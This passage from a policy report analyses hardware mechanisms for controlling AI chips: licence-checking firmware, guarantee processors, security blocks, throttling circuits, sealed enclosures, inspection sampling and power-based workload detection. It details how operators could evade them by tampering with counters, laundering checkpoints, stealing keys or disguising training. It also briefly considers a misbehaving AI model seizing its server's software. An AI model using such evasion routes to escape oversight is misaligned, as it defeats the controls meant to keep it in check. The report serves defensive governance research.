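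Firmware also has to use whatever counters and controls the chip already has. Petrie concedes that an operator might tamper with the wires so that cycles go uncounted, find a way around the usage check, or disable the halting mechanism. He suggests that the chip should cancel the rest of the allowance if several counters disagree. Ansari considers existing counters the cheapest basis for metering but the weakest against a hostile operator, because their makers designed them for debugging and made them accessible through firmware. He would use them for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate.

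*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends supplementing export controls with firmware features of this kind, which it presents as imperfect security that would still reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. That is a reasonable goal for a measure that might take a year to deploy, though it still depends on getting the firmware onto the chips.

### A processor that guards the accelerator

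flexHEG's guarantee processor, which checks an accelerator's work against a signed ruleset, has its own hardware and doesn't depend on the accelerator's firmware. What it can observe and stop depends on where engineers connect it.

The easiest place to put a guarantee processor is beside the accelerator. A data centre could plug it into a spare slot in the server, or replace the module that manages the server with one that contains it. Either might be able to read the accelerator's memory directly. But the management module is off the main data path, so an operator could more easily feed it false readings. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025, NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode also blocked other companies' devices from reading GPU memory, so NVIDIA might have had to change that mode first. A flexHEG prototype exists, but it works by measuring power use.

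Petrie and Aarne prefer to place the guarantee processor on the data path, a design they call an Interlock. The wiring provides complete mediation by routing all data and instructions bound for the accelerator through the Interlock, which can inspect them and hold them back. The Interlock can therefore treat the accelerator as a black box, so the chip's designer wouldn't have to disclose as much about how the accelerator works, and the regulator wouldn't have to trust the accelerator's internal reports as much.

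The Interlock has to keep up with the traffic, which gets heavier closer to the chip. It would also ideally encrypt data leaving the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte, while an H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple integer operations a second. For NVLink traffic between GPUs, this gives

900 × 10⁹ bytes × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3%

of the H100's computing power.

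| Traffic to encrypt | Data per second | Cost as a share of an H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Link towards the wider network | 128 GB | 0.5% |
| NVLink between GPUs | 900 GB | 3% |
| The accelerator's own memory | 3,000 GB | 11% |

These are order-of-magnitude figures, and dedicated encryption circuits might do better. Ansari says nobody has yet addressed how much performance a chip would lose by passing all its traffic through a guarantee processor. The encryption estimate addresses part of that objection, but nobody has measured how much a working Interlock would delay a real training run.

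Petrie and Aarne think the easiest location for outsiders to use is the network interface controller, the card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Data centres can already replace one maker's card with another's, and current cards can encrypt traffic at full speed, so the design might be retrofitted to existing accelerators. But large cloud companies have their own network hardware, which would be costly to replace.

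A network card also doesn't carry NVLink traffic. In a rack where 72 GPUs communicate over NVLink, a guarantee processor on the network card would have to treat the linked GPUs as one unit, and an enclosure would have to block every other route into that unit.

Interlocks could also control which accelerators work together. The operator declares which devices need to communicate, and each guarantee processor looks up or requests the public keys of its approved partners. It then encrypts its outgoing data so that only those partners can read it. An authority could use this to cap the size of a cluster. However, every device holds the keys of all the devices that send it data, so an attacker who breaks into one could read those senders' transmissions or forge new ones.

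### Counting operations across a cluster

Petrie and Aarne's most detailed example is a rule limiting the number of operations that go into one model. Counting chips isn't enough, because a developer could claim that 80% of a data centre serves customers when all of it is training a single model. It could also present successive stages of one large run as separate small runs.

Their method follows the data:

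1. The operator switches every accelerator off and on again to erase stored data.
2. Each Interlock creates a new identifier for its accelerator and sets its operation count to zero.
3. When an accelerator sends data, its Interlock attaches a log of every accelerator whose work might have influenced that data, with a count for each.
4. The receiving Interlock adds any new names to its own log. If a name is already there, it keeps the higher count.

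The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each device kept only one total, B would report 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 to get 5,000. With separate entries, A's log shows 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which add up to the correct total of 3,000.

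A log covering a million accelerators would be about 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this insignificant beside the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange. The log's size would matter more for small messages, since attaching the full log to a 30-megabyte message would double its size. They suggest that some devices could summarise the counts for a group. A record of every operation would be far larger. They estimate it would grow by 10 gigabytes a second in a cluster of a million accelerators, faster than a solid-state drive can write.

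The method's main weakness is data from outside. A developer could save a half-trained model, start a new run with the count at zero, and load the old model as if it were ordinary training data. The Interlock can't tell the difference. Petrie and Aarne propose that the Interlock record a hash of any large amount of outside data and accept the data only if an auditor has inspected it, or if the hash has been on record for a set time. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a delay of three months, a developer who wanted 10²⁷ operations would need ten runs and nine waits, or at least 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne say ten restarts and 30 months, which counts one wait too many.)

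Accelerators without an Interlock create the same problem. Their operations don't appear in any log, and their results enter the cluster as outside data. The count also misses work whose results no accelerator passes on, such as failed attempts to generate training examples.

Every log also depends on an accurate count at each accelerator. An Interlock could get this count from the chip's performance counters, the instructions it receives or its power use. As a check, the guarantee processor could repeat a random sample of the calculations. To keep up with one of the 192 main processing units on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip, it would need about 1/192 of the chip's computing power.

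### The sealed enclosure

The guarantee processor is useful only while it is unaltered and attached to the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne therefore put both in a secure enclosure. The enclosure's design depends on whether the authority wants to discover tampering later or prevent the operator from benefiting from it.

A tamper-evident enclosure needs seals, cameras and inspectors, but probably no battery or self-destruct mechanism. Petrie and Aarne think engineers could adapt existing methods for use in data centres within one to three years. The enclosure would support claims about past use, since inspectors could reject the records of any device with a broken seal. It would not stop an operator who was prepared to break the seal and keep computing.

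A tamper-responsive enclosure is meant to detect and respond to physical tampering by the operator. Engineers could embed a fine conductive mesh in its walls and monitor the mesh's electrical properties, which change if someone drills through it. Other sensors could watch for lasers, radiation and sudden changes in voltage or temperature. A battery would keep all the sensors working if the operator cut the power.

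On detecting an intrusion, the device erases its secret keys, so nobody can use them to sign false claims. But an accelerator doesn't need those keys to multiply matrices. To stop further use, the device has to disable the accelerator as well, and Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this:

- Charged capacitors could send a destructive voltage through the chip. This is the best candidate for retrofitting because it doesn't require changes to the chip itself.
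- Thousands or millions of antifuses could permanently change the circuits so that they no longer work. Engineers would have to design these into the chip.
- A reactive material on the chip's surface could burn out its components. This is the most experimental option.

Any of these would turn a false alarm into the loss of an expensive chip.

A device could also work without a battery by deriving its key from the electrical properties of the enclosure wall, so that damaging the wall would destroy the key. If the key also encrypted the accelerator's firmware, a damaged device couldn't start. But an attacker who obtained one unencrypted copy of the firmware, perhaps from an employee of the chip maker, could use it on every device. Deriving the key can also take seconds, but the device must respond to some attacks within milliseconds.

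Companies have sealed small security processors in this way for decades. AI accelerators are harder to seal because one can produce 1,200 watts of heat, and the air or coolant that removes it has to pass through the wall without giving an attacker a way in. Petrie and Aarne suggest metal foam for air cooling, or a closed loop of coolant that passes its heat to a second loop outside.

An enclosure around a whole rack would be quicker to design than one around each chip, since it wouldn't have to fit closely around a particular chip model. But it would contain more parts that might need repair, and staff couldn't reach them without breaking the seal. A data centre could put spare accelerators in each enclosure and leave failed ones in place, but it would have to pay for the spares. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that the whole system could add 1–2% to costs in typical cases, or 5% if regulation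 required it, without becoming a significant burden.

Retrofitting also leaves time for someone to divert accelerators before the guarantee processor is attached. A guarantee processor on the same piece of silicon as the accelerator would be there from the start, and its signals would be harder to intercept. But the accelerator's maker would have to design it in, and existing chips would not have one. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, but they say early versions may have to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be.

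### Thousands of small locks

A guarantee processor concentrates enforcement in one place, so an attacker has to defeat it only once per device. Petrie's 2025 off-switch design instead spreads enforcement across thousands of checking circuits that he calls security blocks. Each block performs a small job the chip needs and stops when its allowance runs out. One block might add numbers, while another might send a packet of data left if its address starts with 0 and right if it starts with 1.

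The operator can't cut out a block without also losing the useful function. Petrie proposes placing the transistors for the lock next to those for the useful function, so that editing one risks damaging the other. He says in one place that an attacker would have to defeat every block, and in another that a majority would be enough. The number depends on whether the operator can reorganise the work to avoid the parts of the chip that are still locked, so Petrie wants auditors to confirm that several blocks control every route through the chip.

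The blocks would take up little space. Most of each block is the circuit that checks signatures, for which Petrie cites a published design of about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which he rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up

10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

of the chip.

Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors is a tight budget, and he is probably right, since the signature circuit leaves only about 4,000 for everything else. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that a circuit needs extra area to avoid leaking information through its power use and to detect deliberate voltage faults. But blocks three times the size would still use only 1.5% of the chip. The extra design work is a more serious problem than the area, because engineers would have to fit thousands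 of blocks around circuits that already have strict timing requirements.

The authority has to trust the chip's designer and factory to include every block and leave no way around them. Petrie suggests that auditors take apart and photograph a sample of finished chips.

If all the blocks were identical, one mathematical breakthrough could unlock them all. Petrie therefore wants to mix several designs, including some that a quantum computer couldn't break and some that use no cryptography. In one design without cryptography, each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser and requests a random 50 of them each time it needs a licence. Licences might reveal half of the 10,000 bits over five years. An attacker would then have to guess about 25 of the 50 requested bits, which Petrie says would take about a year at one guess a second.

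That estimate assumes the attacker keeps guessing the response to the same request. If the block generates a new request after each wrong guess, some requests will be mostly for bits the attacker already knows. The chance of success then averages 0.75⁵⁰ per attempt, so a correct guess would take about three weeks. This version would need longer delays or more secret bits to provide the protection Petrie claims.

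Nobody can add security blocks to an existing chip. Petrie presents his firmware design as the quick option and the blocks as its more secure successor. Both could use the same process for approving licences.

### Slowing a chip down

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, the July 2026 Princeton University study that objects to full shutdowns, tested ways to slow a GPU by restricting its access to memory. It simulated an NVIDIA A100 running inference, which is the use of a finished model. The model first processes the user's prompt all at once, in the prefill phase, and then generates the answer one token at a time, in the decode phase.

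The researchers chose four controls, three of which act on the L2 cache, memory that all the chip's cores share. They also counted the flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit) that a chip maker would have to add.

| Control at its strongest setting | Performance lost in prefill | Performance lost in decode | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-eighth of the L2 cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
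| L2 cache delay eight times as long | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| One-eighth of the L2 cache's response rate | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| One-eighth of the access to each core's own memory | 63% | 17% | 0 |

The study's headline result is that each control can cut performance by up to 80% with fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops. Two of the controls slightly exceed that number, but all four together would need only about 26,000, which is very few for a modern chip. More importantly, no single control cuts performance in both phases by 80%, so an authority that wanted to slow a whole chatbot service would have to combine at least two.

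The controls also take effect quickly. Cutting the cache size was the slowest, and performance settled within about 80,000 clock cycles. The researchers convert this to about 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's 1.41 billion cycles a second it is about 57 microseconds.

Six programs unrelated to language models, such as scientific simulations, were also tested. The memory controls slowed most of these far less than the AI workload, whereas switching off cores slowed almost everything. A cloud company could therefore use the memory controls to restrict one customer's model while keeping the machine usable for others. But a smuggler could make up for an 80% cut in performance by using five times as many chips.

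The study separates detection from enforcement. Its controls can respond to any trigger, such as a future circuit that recognises dangerous behaviour or a signed message from an authority. The researchers acknowledge that an adversary may try to block an outside message. The operator has the same advantage here as with an order to stop. A chip maker could reverse the default, so that the chip starts in slow mode and needs a current licence to reach full speed.

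The study mainly considers a misbehaving AI model that has gained control of the software on its own server. The researchers also allow for a human adversary with physical access, but they assume that nobody can alter the chip's circuits. This assumption is reasonable for an AI model confined to software, but it leaves out the hardest part of the problem when the adversary is a hostile owner with a laboratory. FlexHEG's enclosure and Petrie's distributed blocks try to address that part.

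The evidence also comes from a simulation of an older chip, which did not test training. The researchers expect the results to carry over to newer GPUs, though the best choice of control may change. Existing chips lack the new circuits, but they can usually adjust their clock speeds to save power. A firmware update might be able to use that ability for enforcement, though it would slow other programs as well. In the simulation, slowing the clock of the chip's internal network to one-eighth of its normal speed cut performance by 87% in prefill and 59% in decode.

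### How close the designs are to use

Ansari's April 2026 survey rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement. Some appear in more than one category because they have both simple and ambitious versions.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud companies' usage records, site inspections, export controls |
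| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Location checks in software, chip registries |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but has no working prototype | Off-switches, flexHEG, on-chip counting of operations, licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | Has no clear route to implementation | Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval, on-chip limits on networking |

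Most of the mechanisms that could control a chip held by a hostile operator are therefore in the bottom two categories. Ansari notes that nobody has fabricated flexHEG or the security blocks, or tested either against physical attack. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne hoped that flexHEG would be ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks unrealistic.

Petrie's estimate of three months for a firmware proof of concept need not contradict these ratings, because it covers only the programming time, with the chip maker's help. Ansari rates hardware-enforced licensing as a whole, and where his sources disagree he takes the more cautious view. He also accepts that systems built on existing commercial attestation could be near-term, as long as they don't have to resist a state.

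The ratings are one author's reading of published work, not based on a poll of engineers or on independent tests. Chip makers and governments may have unpublished work that is further along. The survey also predates the Princeton study, which uses a simulation, not a working chip, to show how throttling circuits might perform.

### Chips already sold

Even a finished design would take years to have much effect, because developers would still have the chips they had already bought. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a maker would need one to four years to add flexHEG to its leading designs. Using Epoch AI's data on NVIDIA chips, they add 2.7 to 3.9 years for a new generation to make the old one uncompetitive for frontier development. If a manufacturer started in January 2027, the older chips would become uncompetitive between late 2030 and late 2034. Ansari cites a similar estimate of 18 months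 to four years for development and four more years for deployment.

Ansari argues that this delay could defeat the idea, because governments can impose new circuits on the whole industry only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. He thinks this leverage could erode by about 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one. The dates are rough, but they leave little time for a project that hasn't begun.

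Developers can also use old chips to fine-tune models or run finished ones after the chips fall behind the frontier. An authority that waits for these chips to be replaced will therefore miss that work for longer than the estimates suggest.

Firmware is the only one of these designs that could reach many existing chips without anyone touching the hardware, but the chips' owners have to install it. Petrie suggests that governments could require the update by law or make it a condition of favourable treatment for future export applications. Chip makers could also make it a condition of the warranty. These incentives should work on a large cloud company that plans to buy more chips.

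*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a US case in which a network smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Whoever has those chips can keep using them without a licence by declining the firmware update that would require one.

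## Which guarantees survive tampering

A smuggler can avoid a licence check that arrives in a firmware update by declining the update. If the check is already in the chip's circuits, the smuggler has to defeat it, and how hard that is depends on what the check relies on. Cryptography is as strong in the operator's building as anywhere else, but physical protection gets weaker as the operator's equipment gets better. Other parts of the scheme depend on an institution, such as a keyholder or an inspectorate, doing its job.

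The table shows whether each of seven guarantees holds against each of the four classes of operator. The entries are for a chip that checks its licence in hardware, built as Petrie or Petrie and Aarne propose. "Holds" means the guarantee follows from the design if engineers build it correctly. "Unproven" means the design includes a defence, but there is no known test of it against that class of operator. In the last row, the entries for hostile operators describe the harm those operators could do to honest ones.

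| Guarantee | What it rests on | Honest | Hostile, with software control | Hostile, with physical access | Well-funded laboratory or state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can forge a licence | Cryptography, and an institution that guards the signing key | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds unless it steals the key or breaks the algorithm |
| Nobody can reuse a licence | Cryptography, and physical protection of the nonce generator or the record of used licences | Holds | Holds | Unproven | Unproven |
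| Every computation passes the check | Physical protection | Holds | Holds if the design has no flaw | Unproven | Probably fails on some chips |
| Reports are true | Cryptography, and physical protection of the key and the meters | Holds | Holds for whatever protected hardware measures | Unproven, and fails on current servers | Probably fails on some chips |
| Expiry stops work | Physical protection | Holds | Holds if the design has no flaw | Unproven | Probably fails on some chips |
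| Someone notices tampering | Physical protection, and an institution that inspects | Holds, with some false alarms | Fails, because the casing stays intact | Likely if inspectors visit | Unproven, and useless if it bars inspectors |
| Honest operators keep their service and secrets | An institution, and reliable hardware | Depends on the authoriser and the rate of false alarms | Could disrupt the authoriser's network | Could disrupt the authoriser's network | Could steal or destroy keys, or plant a flaw in the design |

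### What a valid signature leaves open

The guarantee against forgery is the strongest in the table. Petrie's main design keeps no signing secret in the chip, so the remaining dangers are outside it. Someone could steal the authoriser's private key, or a state could know of an undisclosed weakness in the signature algorithm.

But a valid signature proves only that the holder of the private key signed the message. For an expired licence to stop the chip, several other things have to be true:

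- The chip carries out the check.
- The result of the check controls whether work continues.
- No computation takes a route that avoids the check.
- The usage allowance falls as the chip computes.
- The chip halts when the allowance reaches zero.

A licence expires only if the chip's counter circuit works. If the operator has stopped the counter, a chip that receives a genuine one-day licence can run for years, even though the signature is valid and the authoriser's records are correct. A longer key or a better algorithm would not prevent this, because the operator does not need to forge anything.

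Protection against reuse is only partly cryptographic, because the nonce generator and the record of used licences are hardware in the operator's possession.

An operator who controls only the software can't alter a check built into circuits, but could still find a flaw in its design. The same check in firmware would probably have more flaws. Petrie and Aarne expect that a company evading domestic rules might look for firmware flaws, or buy information about them, because it could plausibly deny having exploited one on purpose.

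Trustworthy reports require a secret signing key and accurate meters. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that current commercial GPUs have no trustworthy way to monitor their own use. Even the H100 has no sealed log, and anyone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress its counters. A regulator could therefore receive a correctly signed report containing a false figure. Physical access is a greater threat because it can expose the key, and researchers obtained attestation keys from current server CPUs this way in 2025. A guarantee processor with its own meters would not depend on the host, but its key and meters would still need physical protection.

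### The cost of each additional chip

A control can be useful without being unbreakable. Petrie and Aarne want circumvention to cost most actors more than they gain from it. Whether it does depends heavily on how much of the cost is paid once and how much is paid again for each chip.

Suppose an operator has *N* locked chips, which are worthless to it until it frees them and worth *V* each afterwards. It spends *F* on learning to defeat the control and then *c* on each chip. Its gain is

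*N*(*V* − *c*) − *F*

and the attack pays if

*c* < *V* − *F*/*N*

If an attack has a fixed cost of $10 million and is used on 10,000 chips, the fixed cost is $1,000 a chip. At $30,000 a chip, the H100 price in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the attack is profitable if freeing each chip costs less than $29,000.

If all the chips depend on one shared secret, the tampering cost per chip falls almost to zero once someone learns it. The operator in the example would spend $10 million and gain chips worth $300 million. It could also sell the secret to others, who would not have to pay for the research. The authoriser's signing key is such a secret, and so is the unencrypted firmware in an enclosure that relies on encryption to disable a damaged device. A logic flaw in a shared design has the same effect.

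Where Petrie's alternative security blocks store secrets, he wants each block's to be different, so that reading one block's secrets doesn't unlock many others. An operator who extracts the secrets from one chip then has to start again on the next. Practice and better equipment will reduce the work per chip but won't eliminate it.

The fixed cost matters less as the number of chips grows.

| Locked chips | Value once freed | Cost per chip below which a $10 million project pays | Cost per chip below which a $1 billion project pays |
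|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $30 million | $20,000 | Never pays |
| 10,000 | $300 million | $29,000 | Never pays |
| 100,000 | $3 billion | $29,900 | $20,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $30 billion | $29,990 | $29,000 |

Making the first break more expensive is therefore a weak deterrent for a large fleet. Designers have to raise the cost of breaking each additional chip, or make attempts fail more often. Petrie and Aarne list success rate, availability of equipment, and the time and money each modification takes among the factors that decide whether a physical attack can scale. If half the attempts ruined the chip, the limit in the 10,000-chip example would fall from $29,000 to $14,000 per attempt.

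A chip's price is only a rough guide to its value, because a state that can't buy accelerators legally may value the computation at far more than $30,000 a chip. The protection needed also depends on the attacker's goal. Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker might need to compromise only one device to steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but thousands or millions to escape a licensing regime. An enclosure that is good enough for licensing could therefore be inadequate for protecting weights.

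O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the designs, so that a successful attack on one would affect only a fraction of all chips. If the 10,000 chips came in four equally common designs and each design cost $10 million to defeat, the break-even cost would fall only to $26,000. Variety therefore does more to limit the damage from a successful attack than to deter an attempt. O'Gara and colleagues also think regular replacement helps, since a maker can fix known weaknesses in each new generation, every two or three years. Chips already sold don't get these fixes.

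Nobody has published a reliable figure for *c*. Petrie and Aarne conclude that states can probably defeat the best current secure enclosures, but that the cost per device is hard to estimate. If defeating an enclosure cost $2,000 per device, it would barely slow down a determined state, but at $50,000 most operators would do better to look for other chips.

### Petrie's reversal

Computer security usually favours the attacker, who needs to succeed only once while the defender has to stop every attempt. Petrie argues that his off-switch reverses this, because an operator would have to get past thousands of security blocks without damaging the circuits those blocks control.

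The argument is strong if the operator has to attack the blocks one by one. Suppose a chip has 10,000 blocks, the operator has a 99.9% chance of defeating each one, and any failure ruins the chip. The chance of freeing the whole chip is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. If defeating half the blocks were enough, as Petrie suggests in one passage, the chance would rise to about 1 in 150.

A cost calculation gives a similar result. In the earlier example, the operator could afford $29,000 per chip, or $2.90 for each of the 10,000 blocks. Petrie adds that the smallest features on leading chips are too small for most common circuit-editing tools to resolve, so an operator would also need unusual equipment.

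However, automation could quickly weaken this defence. At 99.99% reliability per block, the chance of freeing a chip with 10,000 blocks is 37%, and at 99.999% it is 90%. Those are very high success rates for altering circuits, but nobody has measured what a well-equipped laboratory could achieve after practising on thousands of spare chips.

The calculation also assumes that the blocks fail independently. If they share a weakness, the operator again needs to succeed only once. A stolen signing key would work on every block that accepts it. A flaw in the common design or algorithm would be present in every copy, and a route through the chip that no block controls would bypass them all. Petrie's remedies, such as separate keys for each batch and several kinds of block, make the reversal more plausible, but they also give auditors more to understand.

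Ansari points out that the blocks are also exposed across the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. A maker could put such a chip inside a sealed enclosure, which Petrie lists among his possible defences. An operator would then have to open the enclosure undetected before tampering with the blocks.

### Who would make the attempt

Petrie mainly aims to resist a well-funded non-state organisation that wants to unlock chips covertly and in large numbers, such as a secret $1 billion project with expert hardware engineers. His more ambitious aim is to resist a state that has physical access to the chips and doesn't mind being detected. The state may have helped to design or manufacture the chips, and may already have specialised tools and secret knowledge of cryptography.

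Petrie's goal is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, so the design doesn't have to protect every chip. At $30,000 per chip, a $1 billion project to defeat the controls would have to unlock more than 33,000 chips to recover its costs, even if unlocking each one cost nothing extra. It would therefore need either a fleet that large or a use for the computation worth more than the hardware.

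Petrie and Aarne divide adversaries by what they want to hide. A company evading domestic rules would probably tell only a few trusted employees, because anyone who knew might become a whistleblower. But Petrie and Aarne note that larger conspiracies do happen, as when dozens of Volkswagen employees helped modify cars to pass emissions tests. A state secretly breaking a treaty could assign hundreds of specialists to the work. A state that had openly abandoned the treaty could use thousands, and could turn any weakness they found into a routine process for all its chips.

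An operator that tampers in secret has to avoid leaving evidence, which rules out some attacks and limits how many chips it can alter. These limits don't apply to an operator that tampers openly, so tamper evidence alone won't stop it.

### What inspectors can detect

Suppose an operator has altered 5% of its chips, and every alteration leaves a visible mark. An inspector who examines one chip at random has a 95% chance of missing the tampering. If the inspector examines *n* randomly chosen chips, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is

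1 − 0.95ⁿ

With 59 chips, this comes to about 95%. The percentage hardly depends on fleet size, so 59 inspections are about as informative for 200,000 chips as for 10,000. Five percent of a 200,000-chip fleet is 10,000 chips, the scale of misuse that Petrie wants to prevent.

The result is much more sensitive to the share of altered chips and the quality of the seals. If the operator had altered only 1% of a large fleet, inspectors would need to examine 299 chips for the same confidence. If the operator had altered 5% but inspectors recognised only half of the alterations they saw, they would need to examine 119. Petrie and Aarne mention reports of people defeating Cold War seals, but think it would still be difficult to tamper with a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing.

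The inspectors also have to choose the chips themselves, and the operator has to produce the ones they choose. Petrie and Aarne warn that an operator could alter a small number of chips and report them as lost. If 5% were altered, a sample of 59 would include about three of them on average. Avellar and Grunewald cite an annual replacement rate of 0.45%. At that rate, faults would explain a missing chip in only about one in four such samples, so three missing chips would be suspicious. The authoriser would have to treat missing chips as a warning instead of sampling others in their place.

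Staff may need to break a seal to make repairs, so a broken seal doesn't prove tampering. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which had 466 interruptions in 54 days, many of them caused by faulty hardware. They suggest supervising maintenance so that an operator can't disguise tampering as a repair.

Seals also can't reveal that an operator exploited a software flaw without opening the casing. This is one reason inspection has to be part of a larger system. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, takes this view in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. Its design treats access controls, guards and inspections as prerequisites, and does not rely on seals or hardware signing keys as the only defence.

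Ansari argues, by analogy with nuclear inspections, that the right standard for these controls is tamper evidence rather than absolute tamper resistance. This is persuasive when the operator has something to lose, because inspections can deter an operator who fears a fine, the loss of future chips or the collapse of an agreement. But the operator keeps whatever it computed before the inspectors arrived.

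Petrie and Aarne offer the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, saying that surprise inspections made secret violations riskier. This is a poor example for their case, because the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years while party to the treaty.

### What honest operators could lose

Stronger defences against hostile operators can harm honest ones. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a low rate of false alarms could disrupt training on thousands of chips. If each enclosure raised a false alarm once in ten years, a fleet of 10,000 chips would have about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. If each alarm destroyed a $30,000 chip, the operator would lose $30 million a year, a tenth of the fleet's value. An alarm that only erased keys or called an inspector would cost much less, but would leave the accelerator usable.

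Petrie and Aarne also worry that a state involved in designing the hardware might plant a flaw that lets it sabotage other countries' accelerators. The flaw could cause an obvious shutdown, triggered by a signal or timer, or small errors that slow a project without revealing their cause. O'Gara and colleagues note that the complexity of modern chips makes it harder for an attacker to find a security circuit, but also harder for a defender to find a hidden malicious one.

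Secrecy depends on what leaves the chip and who can read it. A simple licence check needs to send only nonces, whereas a system that reports on workloads could expose trade secrets or military work. Cryptography can protect a report in transit, but once the authority receives it, only the authority's rules and staff can keep it secret.

O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a built-in way for government agencies to listen to calls once they had established their legal authority. Objections to surveillance and weaknesses in the technology kept it from wide use. A licensing chip would have a different purpose, but its makers would have to persuade buyers who remember Clipper.

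### Missing tests

There is no known independent test of Petrie's security blocks, a guarantee processor on an accelerator's data path, or a sealed enclosure around a modern AI accelerator. Petrie and Aarne list red-team testing, in which specialists try to defeat a system on its owner's behalf, as future work. The table's entries for hostile operators with physical access are therefore based on argument and on experience with other devices.

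The best comparison is with the small security modules that banks and other companies use to protect cryptographic keys. The US government's FIPS 140 standard rates their defences. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the highest rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of any of the four, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. The lack of known breaks suggests that engineers can build enclosures that resist skilled civilian attackers.

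O'Gara and colleagues point out that much of the research on hardware security concerns low-power devices such as smartcards, while an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and has a far more complex package. They say that nobody has extensively tested existing protections on such chips. They suggest starting with reprogrammable chips as stand-ins if chip makers won't cooperate. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, adds that the current standard, FIPS 140-3, was not written explicitly with state adversaries in mind, and calls for a stricter specification.

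The agenda cites estimates that hardware that can resist tampering by states would take 18 months to four years to develop. Ansari cites the same range from Aarne and colleagues for developing on-chip mechanisms, so the two estimates may come from one source.

In experiments on GPUs, Monfared and colleagues sent a chip randomised calculations and timed the answers, since a chip that is busy with other work should respond more slowly. Their method doesn't need trusted hardware, and their results suggest that it can reveal activity the operator hasn't declared. They describe the measurements as rough indicators, not proofs that could withstand every adversary. The method also doesn't stop a chip from computing.

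A useful test of an enclosure or a security block would continue after testers defeated the first device. They would need to record how much it cost to defeat the tenth and the hundredth, how many devices they ruined, and how many they could restore without leaving visible marks. Those results would supply the missing values in the cost and inspection calculations. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the whole development programme for a working flexHEG system would cost $10 million to $100 million, far less than the $120 billion that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates for replacing 4 million H100s.

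The main obstacle to securing AI chips may be delays and lost performance rather than money. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that security is especially difficult when the same chip runs the AI work and verifies it, because strengthening the security features can delay or change the whole product. One hardware security expert told its researchers that it was "very difficult" to convince hardware companies to give up performance for security. The paper therefore considers separate verification hardware, which engineers could design for security without delaying the accelerator.

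## Measuring and enforcing outside the operator's control

A regulator that can't trust an operator's chip can measure it with an external sensor or have another company control who uses it. The regulator must still trust the sensor, which it can own, or the company, which has less to gain from cheating than the operator does.

### Reading the power cable

Every operation on a chip uses electricity, and the plug-in GPU cards that recent studies tested draw most of their power through a cable. An inspector can clamp a Rogowski coil around that cable and record the signal on separate equipment. The coil is a loop of wire that picks up changes in the magnetic field around a current. Its signal doesn't pass through the GPU's counters, firmware or driver, which a hostile operator can falsify. To change the coil's reading, the operator has to change the current, which usually means changing the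 work the chip does.

The regulator still has to trust the sensor, its seal and its data link. A badly calibrated sensor gives wrong readings even if nobody cheats. Without a seal or a guard, the operator could unclip the coil or feed the chip through a second cable. An operator who can cut into the data link could replay yesterday's readings. Signing each batch of readings together with a fresh nonce would prevent that, but the sensor would then hold a key that also needs protection. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, expect a probe to need tamper-resistant protection and probably continuous on-site monitoring.

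A coil and a recorder should still be easier to protect than an accelerator, because they produce little heat and a regulator can replace them without waiting for a new generation of chips.

### Recognising training

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 930 five-second samples of the current drawn by one NVIDIA H200 while it ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. They built a classifier to sort the samples into training, inference and non-AI work, and it was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data. Training stands out mainly because power use dips briefly during the optimiser update, the step that changes the model's weights. The dip occurs because the chip is waiting for its memory.

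They also disguised training as inference in four ways and tested each disguise on a classifier trained on the other three. The classifiers caught at least 99% of the samples for three of the disguises but only 48–88% for the fourth. Adding a rule to detect the power dip raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, and a 69% slowdown would make a training run take more than three times as long.

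This kind of classifier needs examples of prohibited work, so a regulator has to guess what cheating will look like. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead fitted a model only to permitted work that the operator had declared, and used it to flag anything different. He set the threshold for flagging using separate recordings of permitted work. His data were 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, in which the permitted work was inference with a small language model and idling.

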